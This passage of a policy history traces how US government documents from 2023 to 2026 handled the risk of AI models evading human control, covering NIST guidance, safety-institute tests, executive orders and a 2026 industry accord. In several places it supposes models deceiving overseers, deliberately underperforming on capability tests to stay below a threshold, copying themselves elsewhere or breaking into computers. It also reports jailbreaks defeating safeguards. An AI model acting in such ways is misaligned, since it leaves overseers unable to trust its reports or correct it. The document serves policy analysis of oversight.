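The order also told the Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency, to produce guidelines for assessing and managing the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of dual-use foundation models. NIST released the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) on July 26, 2024, exactly 270 days after Biden signed the order. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which wrote the draft, used the order's definition to decide which models the advice covered and addressed only the risk that people would deliberately misuse them.

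The U.S. AI Safety Institute built its advice around "threat profiles". For each one, a developer names a malicious actor, the task the actor wants to accomplish, and the model abilities that would help. A profile might describe a criminal gang that wants to break into a bank's computers with a model that can find software flaws. The developer would estimate how much the model would help the gang, test the relevant skills, add safeguards before release, and watch for misuse afterward.

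A model that evades its overseers without being told to does not fit this procedure, because there is no malicious person to profile. The developer could treat the model itself as the actor, but the institute defined misuse risk as the risk that a model "will be deliberately misused to cause harm" and excluded accidental harms from both drafts.

Some of the advice would still help against loss of control. The institute recommended testing a model during training as well as afterward, which might reveal early on that the model is good at deception. It also recommended limiting access to the weights and guarding against large data transfers out of the company. Those precautions are meant to stop thieves, but they could also obstruct a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere. If no safeguard was good enough, the institute suggested that a developer might delay the model or, in the first draft,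 not develop it at all.

The advice on testing is less useful for this purpose because it assumes that the model is not working against its testers. In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute told developers to get the best performance they could from a model by adjusting its instructions, adding software tools or training it further, and then to allow for the possibility that a real attacker would have more time and money than the testers. If a model deliberately did badly on tests, further training might expose the ability it was hiding, but the institute did not discuss that possibility in its recommendations on testing.

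The second draft also has an appendix on ways to measure a model's abilities. In one example experiment, a person negotiates with a model and then grades its performance. A developer could adapt this experiment to study deception, but someone else would have to check what the model told the participant against the facts, because a participant whom the model had fooled would be a poor judge of its honesty.

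The institute had good reason to limit its guide's scope. Advice about terrorists and criminals is already complicated, and in both drafts the institute referred developers to other NIST guidance for the risks it left out. But the order had asked for guidelines on safety and trustworthiness in general, and a guide to misuse could meet only part of that request.

The gap widened in the second draft, which the institute released on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute responded to comments from more than 70 experts on the first draft by adding "extensive" appendices on two high-priority areas, chemical and biological misuse and cyber misuse. It did not add one on evasion. In the 16-page chemical and biological appendix, the institute went slightly beyond deliberate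 misuse, suggesting that organizations might also consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise.

Both versions of the guidance were voluntary. NIST accepted comments on the second draft until March 15, 2025, and does not appear to have published a final version since. According to a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), an article on an AI auditing firm's website, the project was still active on August 14, 2025. Its status after that date is unclear from the update.

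### The AI Safety Institute's tests

In August 2024, the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The agreements were separate from the reports that BIS collected. They let the institute examine the models itself, while BIS had to rely on developers' accounts of their own tests.

That year the institute published the results of two tests it had conducted with its British counterpart, the first of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second of OpenAI's o1. The table shows what the two institutes tested and the American institute's cyber result for each model.

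| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model released | October 22, 2024 | December 5, 2024 |
| Results published | November 19, 2024 | December 18, 2024 |
| Areas tested | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cyber, software and AI development |
| Cyber challenges solved, out of 40 | 13 | 18 |
| Deception tested as a separate area | No | No |

In the cyber tests, the institutes gave each model software tools and let it work through a task step by step. Most of the American challenges came from competitions in which human teams hunt for a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by breaking into a computer or cracking a code. OpenAI's o1 had ten attempts at each challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). It passed only if it submitted the correct flag.

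The tests of software and AI development are the most relevant to loss of control, because a model would probably need such skills to act for long without human help. In one set of tasks, o1 had to improve another AI model. On a scale where 100 percent meant the greatest improvement people had achieved, o1 averaged 48 percent, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The tasks measured o1's engineering ability but not whether it would report honestly on its work.

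The American institute tested safeguards with publicly known "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, they worked in most cases. That result supports the order's sentence on safeguards, under which such protections did not exempt a model from the definition. It has little bearing on the evasion clause, because the testers were deceiving the model and the clause concerns models that deceive people.

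The American tests might still have revealed some deception, because cyber specialists read records of what o1 had done and could have noticed if it had cheated or hidden something. But their task was to judge the realism of the challenges and the model's strengths and limitations. The two institutes described their results as a "partial assessment" and warned against taking them as showing that a model was safe to release.

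OpenAI was meanwhile studying deception, a danger that the government's definition included but its tests had left out. The *o1 System Card* (2024), the company's report on the model's safety, describes research on monitoring o1's chain of thought for deception. The chain of thought is the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, so a monitor can look for places where the reasoning and the answer disagree.

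### The memorandum of October 24, 2024

The order had also called for a memorandum on AI and national security. Biden signed it almost a year later, and the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the institute the companies' main contact in government for voluntary safety testing. The institute had 180 days to seek preliminary tests of at least two "frontier AI models" before their release, a deadline that fell after Biden left office. The tests were to assess whether the models could:

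- help with offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior";
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such abilities.

The institute could add other risks it identified. In a passage on the institute's long-term testing program, Biden listed "system autonomy" alongside cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

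The third item is the closest to the evasion clause, but it requires the behavior to be autonomous and malicious, whereas the clause requires deception or obfuscation and does not require autonomy. A model that attacked a hospital's computers without instructions would match the memorandum's wording even if it made no effort to hide. A model that lied to its overseers to avoid being corrected would match the clause, but a tester might hesitate to call the lie malicious if it did no other harm.

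The memorandum's wording is easier to test in one respect, because a tester can see whether a model completes a harmful task without help. It also clearly refers to the model's own behavior, while the evasion clause leaves unclear who does the evading. But it drops the idea of oversight, so an agency could have carried out every test on the list without learning whether a model's supervisors could trust its answers.

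Biden asked for less on autonomy in the guidance for developers than in the tests. The institute was to issue guidance for developers of dual-use foundation models on measuring biological, chemical and cyber abilities, on societal risks such as impersonation, and on protections against malicious or improper use. The topics did not include autonomous behavior, which may help explain why the institute added no appendix on it to the second draft of AI 800-1.

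The classified work followed the same pattern. The National Security Agency was to develop tests for cyber threats, and the Energy Department was to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks. Several agencies were to plan tests for chemical and biological weapons. The Energy Department's tests had to cover models as they were and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which resembles the definition's phrase "could be easily modified". The memorandum's public text assigns no agency a classified test of autonomy or deception, though there is also a classified annex.

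Biden told several agencies to prioritize research on AI safety and suggested interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as one possible subject. Interpretability methods might eventually help overseers catch a model whose answers do not match what it has computed.

### Why did evasion get less attention?

The table compares how the documents treated the definition's three dangers.

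| Document | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Evasion of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA report, July 2024 | Recommended for research | Recommended for research | Mentioned, but called too speculative to discuss in depth |
| AI 800-1, first draft, July 2024 | Developed as a misuse risk | Developed as a misuse risk | Quoted, then reworded as a kind of misuse |
| AI 800-1, second draft, January 2025 | Developed further, with a chemical and biological appendix | Developed further, with an appendix | Quoted in the definition, then dropped |
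| Claude 3.5 Sonnet test, November 2024 | Biology tested | Tested | Not tested as a separate area |
| o1 test, December 2024 | Biology tested | Tested | Not tested as a separate area |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Tests, guidance and classified work | Tests, guidance and classified work | Partly developed, as tests of autonomous malicious behavior |

No official appears to have explained the difference publicly. It may have arisen because nobody had an accepted way to measure evasion. For cyberattacks, the institutes could use public challenges with known answers and compare a model's results with human teams' times. Deception is harder to score because testers don't notice it when it succeeds.

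Other agencies also helped the American institute with its main subjects. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests of o1, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. No federal agency specialized in models that deceive their overseers.

Despite the difficulty of measurement, officials could study some of the skills a model would need to escape control. The British institute later published results on autonomy in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, including simplified tests of whether models could copy themselves onto other computers, though those tests do not measure deception. The American institute admitted in both drafts of its guidance that methods for assessing misuse were also immature, but it still wrote about misuse at length.

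The other likely reason is that officials thought the danger was remote. NTIA, for one, called the risk speculative. But Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as admitting that it could offer "relatively little insight" into future open models. The memorandum suggests that the White House was more concerned, since Biden probably would not have asked for tests of autonomous malicious behavior within six months if his advisers had thought such behavior was decades away.

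NTIA's choice probably had more to do with how remote the risk seemed, and the institute's with its lack of tests and specialists. Without tests, officials had little evidence that models could evade control, so they had little reason to put money and staff into designing tests. NTIA's plan for open models depended on early warnings from closed ones, but the institute's published tests would have revealed deception only if a tester happened to notice it.

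## What ended when the order was revoked in January 2025?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The evasion clause lost its legal force that day, along with the rest of the definition and the order's instruction to the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers. The government kept its power to demand such reports, because that power comes from the Defense Production Act. Nobody appears to have mentioned the evasion clause in the debate over the revocation.

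### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Executive Order 14110 is item (ggg) on the list. The opening section, which gives reasons for the whole list, criticizes Biden's policies on diversity, the border and climate but does not mention AI.

Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that some existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation", and he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his science adviser, his national security adviser and his new special adviser for AI and crypto to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. If they found an action that might obstruct the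 new policy, the agency responsible had to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. In the meantime, agencies had to grant every available exemption.

The three advisers also had 180 days to produce an AI action plan. Executive Order 14179 defines only "artificial intelligence", citing the same statute as Biden's order. It does not replace the category of dual-use foundation models.

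In a March 17, 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, Trump attributed the revocation of Biden's AI order to Executive Order 14148. Some accounts, including one by the privacy group EPIC (2025), date the revocation to January 23, but the order Trump signed that day describes Biden's as already "revoked". Trump wrote to the Speaker because Biden's order had amended a 2015 order declaring a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. That emergency remained in effect, but the AI reports had never depended on it.

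### The campaign promise and the reasons

Soon after Biden signed the order, Trump began saying he would get rid of it, according to Fortune (2024). The Republican Party put the promise in its 2024 platform, which convention delegates adopted on July 15 (Ballotpedia, *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*). The platform called the order "dangerous" and claimed it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The campaign did not respond to Fortune's request for more details.

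Two of Trump's supporters in the technology industry were more specific. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a member of Meta's board, objected to government scrutiny of models based on how much computation they involved. He feared that the United States would "deliberately hamstring" itself while China moved ahead. His business partner, Ben Horowitz, had earlier criticized attempts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D", as TIME reported. FLOPs are the floating-point operations that the compute threshold counted. Both men discussed their proposals with Trump at a dinner. They objected to the threshold that decided who had to report, but did not appear to object to the definition's list of dangers.

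The White House's January 23 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), gives the fullest official explanation. It describes the order's requirements for companies as "unnecessarily burdensome" and a threat to American technological leadership, but does not name any of these requirements or estimate their cost. The reporting requirement was the most obvious candidate for such a burden, but judging by BIS's estimate of the hours involved, it would have been a small one for the few wealthy companies it covered.

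Carl Szabo of NetChoice, an industry group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order created "new, complex burdens on small businesses". That complaint does not fit the reporting requirement either, because small businesses could not afford to cross the threshold. A company might more reasonably have worried that the reports would lead to licensing.

Adam Thierer, who had told Congress that Biden was misusing the Defense Production Act, said the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree". The R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* reproduces his remarks. His objection applies to the whole order, including the evasion clause. It also applies to the clause's removal, because Trump revoked Biden's order with another executive order.

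### What the critics said

Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under Biden, called the revocation a "politically motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had also worked in that office, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that he expected the revocation to embolden companies to pause their safety measures and perhaps to resist working with safety institutes abroad.

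EPIC argued there was no evidence that basic transparency and reporting had slowed the spread of AI. That is a fair answer to the claim that the order was already doing damage. But compulsory reporting had lasted only a year, and the quarterly system had never started, so neither side had much experience to draw on.

Critics also claimed public support. In a late June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, reported by TIME, 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be first with extremely powerful AI. The question offered a choice between two broad attitudes, so the results are weak evidence of whether voters wanted to keep this order.

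The closest this commentary came to the evasion clause was an anecdote in The Philadelphia Inquirer. According to his deputy chief of staff at the time, Biden grew more worried about AI after watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a sentient machine goes rogue and threatens the world. The anecdote suggests that loss of control was on the president's mind in 2023, which slightly supports reading the clause as addressing that risk, but the newspaper did not connect it with the definition.

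Dan Hendrycks, whose work the 2023 paper had cited in its footnote on evading control, also commented on the promised repeal. He told TIME that AI safety and risks to national security were bipartisan issues, but did not mention deception or control. People probably said little about the clause partly because it had done so little. It had led to no published test or guidance and no known report from a company, so opponents of the order could not show that it was a burden, and supporters could not name a protection that repeal would remove.

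### What lost its legal force

The revocation directly ended only those measures that depended on the order itself. The table separates them from measures with another legal basis.

| Measure | Basis | Effect of the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Definition, including the evasion clause | The order | Lost its force |
| Instruction to Commerce to collect reports | The order | Lapsed |
| Power to demand information from companies | Defense Production Act | None |
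| Confidentiality of survey answers | Defense Production Act | None |
| Proposed reporting rule | The act and the order | Lost one of its stated authorities and stalled |
| National security memorandum of October 2024 | A separate presidential directive | Not revoked, but put under review |
| AI Safety Institute's agreements with companies | Consent of both sides | None directly |
| Export control on model weights | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | None directly |

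Most of the order's other work was already finished. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that agencies had written their reports and that anyone could still build on them. NTIA's report and NIST's drafts on misuse still quote the evasion clause, but those documents were never binding. Work in progress was more vulnerable. *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) reports that agencies froze their work on Biden's AI policies as soon as Trump revoked the order.

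O'Brien and Parvini describe the reporting requirement as the one major piece of the order still in operation. In *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*, MacKenzie, of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote that the repeal ended developers' duty to share safety test results. The duty did end in practice, but the order was not the only legal basis for the reports. BIS's proposed rule in the Federal Register listed three authorities: the act, Biden's AI order, and Executive Order 13603, in which President Obama assigned the act's powers to various departments in 2012. Of these, Trump revoked only the AI order. Both of his January orders also state that they do not impair any authority the law gives to a department.

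BIS could therefore have sent developers a new survey the day after the revocation, including questions about deception if it tied them to the defense industry's needs, but it had no reason to do so under a president who had just condemned such requirements. In February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, the first model known to have crossed the compute threshold, and BIS had no standing instruction to ask for its test results.

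TIME reported in 2024 that most leading AI companies had promised, at a summit in Seoul that May, to share safety testing information with governments voluntarily. The end of compulsory reporting therefore might not have immediately affected national security. But a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no fine, and it can choose which results to share.

Most powers under the Defense Production Act, including the power to demand information, are temporary and were due to expire on September 30, 2025, unless Congress renewed them. Congress apparently did, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still threatening to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026, and a House bill from that year would revise its provisions on collecting information. Neither fact shows how long the renewal lasts. A future president who wanted to restore the AI reports would need the act to be in force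 or a new law.

### The answers companies had already given

Neither of Trump's orders mentions the mandatory survey of January 2024 or tells BIS to return or destroy the answers. The act's confidentiality rule still protects any answers that companies asked to keep secret, including through a criminal penalty for officials who leak them.

Executive Order 14179 presumably required Trump's advisers to review the survey, and BIS may have dropped any questions companies had not yet answered. There is no public account of what BIS did. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted in January 2025 that little was known about how the confidential exchanges had worked, even while they were going on.

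The answers have also lost much of their value because they describe models, plans and security measures as of early 2024, before any model was known to have crossed the threshold. Without regular updates, officials could not use them to follow what developers did next.

### What happened to the proposed reporting rule?

BIS published its proposed reporting rule a little over four months before Trump took office and had not finalized it by then. IAPP wrote that the revocation halted the rulemaking. No final rule or formal withdrawal can be found, so the proposal may be dormant. An agency can leave a proposed rule unfinished for years without announcing that it has abandoned it.

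Agencies list the rules they are working on in the government-wide, twice-yearly Unified Agenda. The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* (2025) says the September 4, 2025 edition also includes rules that agencies had withdrawn since the previous one, such as Biden-era projects that the new administration no longer appeared to be pursuing. Listing a rule does not commit an agency to finish it, but under another of Trump's orders, an agency generally may not issue a rule that is missing from the latest agenda unless the White House budget director approves it in writing. To revive the reporting rule, BIS would have to list it in the agenda or get that approval, and also remove the rule's reliance on Biden's order.

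The evasion clause might have lasted longer if BIS had finalized its proposed rule before the order was revoked. The proposal included the clause, so a final rule would have put it into the Code of Federal Regulations, the collection of binding agency rules. Revoking the order would not have removed it from there. BIS would normally have needed another rulemaking to remove it, although it could have stopped enforcing the rule much sooner.

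On March 13, 2026, the White House office that reviews regulations announced that BIS had withdrawn a different AI rule, a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", which it had submitted on February 26. According to the official description, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the rule concerned exports and would have rescinded parts of a regulation from January 2025. The government identifies that export regulation as RIN 0694-AJ90 and the reporting proposal as RIN 0694-AJ55.

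### The memorandum and the AI Safety Institute

Trump left Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum off his list of revocations. Executive Order 14148 gave the national security adviser 45 days, until March 6, 2025, to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which ones to rescind. Biden's instruction to test models for autonomous malicious behavior therefore remained formally in place after the evasion clause was revoked. The review was due to finish before April 22, the AI Safety Institute's deadline for seeking its first tests under the memorandum.

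The institute also continued to operate after the revocation. In *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, Frazier (2025) expected the new administration to focus less on safeguards and more on promoting AI development. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name.

The revocation did not cancel the institute's voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, though either side could presumably have stopped cooperating. These agreements became more important for giving officials access to unreleased models after compulsory reporting ended. But they were a poor substitute for that reporting on the capabilities covered by the evasion clause, because the institute's published tests had not treated deception as a separate area.

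### The export control on model weights

A week before Biden left office, BIS issued the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion," a regulation that gave the compute threshold a much stronger role. It mainly covered exports of advanced chips, but it also restricted exports of model weights for the first time. The threshold was adjustable, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies.

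The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains how the control would have worked. A company could not send the weights of a covered model to China, Russia or other countries under a US arms embargo. In most of the world, only companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allied countries could store the weights, and their data centers had to meet strict security standards. Models whose weights anyone could download were exempt.

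Biden's order had used computation to decide who must give the government information, whereas this regulation used it to decide where a company could keep its model. Computation is a weak measure of danger, and that weakness matters more under the regulation because a mistake can wrongly restrict where a company keeps its model, not just add paperwork. The regulation also exempted any model whose weights had been published, no matter how well the model could deceive its overseers.

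Revoking Executive Order 14110 did not end this control, because BIS had issued it under a 2018 export statute. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. In April, seven Republican senators urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the regulation, arguing that it would push other countries toward cheap Chinese technology. On May 13, BIS announced that it was rescinding the regulation (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told officials not to enforce it, according to *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis.

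BIS kept some control over what people could do with AI. According to Kirkland & Ellis, BIS warned in a policy statement from the same day that exporting advanced chips might require a license if the exporter knew that someone would use them to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of companies based in China. The warning covered human misuse, and there was no equivalent for models that escape their developers' control.

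The regulation formally remained in place long after its end was announced. According to the law firm Baker Botts, BIS planned to propose a replacement by August 2025 but missed that target. In mid-2026, another firm, Miller & Chevalier, wrote that BIS was still not enforcing the regulation but had not yet removed it from the Code of Federal Regulations.

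## What has taken the clause's place in American law and policy?

No federal statute or order now in force appears to repeat the evasion clause. President Trump's closest replacement for Biden's definition is in Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, which identifies models by their skill at cyberattacks and asks companies to cooperate voluntarily. The idea behind the clause survives mainly in state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that evade the control of their developers or users, and requires developers to report some kinds of deception. A 2024 House bill on exports used the clause's exact words, but Congress never enacted it.

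### Executive Order 14409 and the covered frontier model

In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials were already considering whether to examine such models before release. An early draft of the order would reportedly have made these examinations compulsory. In May, Trump declined to sign another draft, which gave the government 90 days with each model. In June, he signed a version that reduced this to 30 days.

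Under the order, as printed in the Federal Register, several agencies develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has crossed it and is therefore a covered frontier model. A developer can ask the government for this decision while the model is in development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

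| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | Weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control, as examples | Cyber capabilities |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training, for most models | Result on classified cyber tests |
| Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory reports | Voluntary access |
| What the government receives | Training plans, security measures and test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
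| Main agencies | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| Publicity | Definition and threshold public, reports confidential | Tests classified, threshold unpublished |

Trump's order uses a model's capabilities as its trigger, while Biden's order used them only in its definition. Because the government runs the tests, a company cannot escape the threshold by declining to look for dangerous abilities, but it can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers refuse, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

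Whether a model qualifies depends on how good it is at breaking into computers, not on whether it obeys or deceives its operators. The Congressional Research Service describes the change as an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack.

A model could still use deception to stay below the threshold by deliberately doing badly on the cyber tests, and the NSA would have no obvious reason to examine it again. The order does not address this possibility, and because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot check whether officials have allowed for it. Officials who had a model for a month might notice it misleading them, although the order lets developers attach conditions to how the government uses its access.

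Another section directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The section is aimed at human criminals. If an agent broke into a computer against its operator's wishes, prosecutors would have trouble showing that the operator had used it to commit a crime.

### Did the government define a covered frontier model by August 1?

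The order gave the agencies 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to set the threshold. They apparently met the deadline, but the White House did not publish the result. On August 3, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official said the framework was final but gave no details of its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

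The definition seems to exist, because the White House plans to share the criteria, along with the method for assessing cyber capabilities, only with developers and researchers who need the criteria, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian summary of reporting by Axios. An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft.

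That arrangement revived Senator Cruz's complaint about Biden's order, that the rules favored large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote on September 9 that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. Developers of open-source models had largely missed out on the preview. The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still not public. The White House does not appear to have published it since.

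Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework mentions evading human control. The order gives some reason to doubt that it does, because Trump told the agencies to base the threshold on cyber capabilities, and a threshold for deception would have gone beyond that instruction. But the agencies could have included deception elsewhere, such as in a list of things to examine during the 30 days.

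In June, Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) objected to the secrecy. The order does not require the agencies to tell Congress which models they have designated. Biden's definition, though vague, was public.

### The suspension of an Anthropic model

By July 2026 the administration had gone beyond voluntary cooperation. In its July 9 explainer, the Congressional Research Service lists among the administration's other approaches "requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier AI model showing advanced cyber capabilities". It does not name the model or the legal authority the government used. It suggests that Congress consider how the requirement might affect companies' compliance and future policy.

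Executive Order 14409 does not supply an obvious authority for the suspension. Its section on frontier models creates only a voluntary framework and states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The administration may have relied on an existing statute, or Anthropic may have complied with a demand that it could have challenged in court. The suspension may not have been isolated, since an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office in July refers to White House "clampdowns" on advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic over possible security risks.

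Suspending access to a model is a much stronger measure than Biden's reporting requirements, which did not let officials block a release. Trump had condemned Biden's order for burdening companies, yet within 18 months his administration had made a company withdraw access to a model. It acted because of the second danger in Biden's definition, cyberattacks, and evasion of human control apparently played no part.

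The suspension is separate from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which Defense Secretary Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, on the new order's provision that lets officials help choose which partners get early access. He worried that the order could become another weapon against companies in conflict with the administration.

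### What the government requires of the AI it buys

Three days after signing the order, Trump issued instructions for military and intelligence agencies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 24, 2024. Biden's instruction to test models for autonomous malicious behavior therefore ended on June 5, 2026, more than 16 months after the evasion clause did.

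Trump told the agencies to make sure all AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines these terms, but Biden's order left "control" and "oversight" undefined. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the ability to watch how a system works and what results it produces, and to correct it when necessary.

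The second definition covers both parts of "human control or oversight", since monitoring a system is oversight and correcting it is control. It applies however the operators lose the ability to do either. A model that hid its mistakes from a military analyst would fail the requirement, and so would one whose activity log was broken, but the evasion clause covered only the model that hid its mistakes.

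But the requirement applies to far fewer situations, because it is a condition of government purchases. The government chooses a product, writes its demands into the contract, and can cancel if the supplier does not meet them. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's policies to become contract terms. Companies that do not sell to these agencies do not have to follow them.

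Biden's order used a reporting trigger instead. A developer with a large enough training run had to report it whether or not the government was a customer, but did not have to make the model controllable. Suppose a company discovers that its newest model, which it uses only for its own research, has been lying to its engineers. The memorandum does not apply to that model. Biden's order would have applied if the company had crossed the compute threshold, though the order's interim list of test results did not include deception. If the company instead offered the model to the Air Force, the memorandum would give the Air Force a reason to refuse it, whatever the model's size.

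The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that have a repeated pattern of conduct contrary to the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. A developer's ability to switch off its model remotely can be a threat from the Pentagon's point of view, but it is a basic safeguard for someone worried about loss of control.

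Agencies also had to prioritize research on steerability and controllability, and to submit standard testing methods by early October 2026. Those methods could provide the measurements of deception that the AI Safety Institute lacked in 2024. But the memorandum does not mention deception, and officials may classify some of the methods.

### Control in the AI Action Plan and the White House accord

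Trump's advisers had treated control as a research problem a year earlier. On July 23, 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had requested when he replaced Biden's policy. The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. It recommends a program led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, on interpretability, AI control systems and resistance to attack.

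A separate part of the plan recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, evaluate frontier models for national security risks, with cyberattacks and weapons as the main examples. The plan funds research into controlling AI but does not list loss of control among the dangers officials should test for, much as Biden's agencies had done in practice. It does not require developers to report anything.

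In several incidents in the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside computers. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the next presidential document on the subject, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord created no new legal duty, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

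The companies agreed to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and use, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* includes the accord's text. Alignment usually means how well a model's goals and behavior match what its developer intends, so a model that set out to deceive its developer would be poorly aligned. The phrase about unintended access clearly concerns the model's own behavior, whereas the evasion clause left unclear whether it did. But a model can break into a computer without deceiving anyone, and the accord does not mention deception or evasion of oversight.

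Each company also promised an internal team to check that its controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to receive their reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no common auditor and that there is no single testing method. An auditor might discover that a model had learned to fool the company's monitoring, because the monitoring would then not be "operating as intended". The auditor would report this to the board, but the accord does not require anyone to tell the government.

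According to Business Standard, Trump also signed an order that day telling agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition of the new term within 60 days, by November 28. A definition based on general ability might not mention control. The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will later become law.

### The House bill that copied the clause

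By then, some of the clause's words had appeared in proposed legislation. The clearest copy is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), or ENFORCE Act. Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, introduced it on May 8, 2024, with one Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. Its definition of a "covered artificial intelligence system" repeats the evasion clause word for word as the last of three examples, after weapons and cyberattacks, and keeps most of the safeguards sentence.

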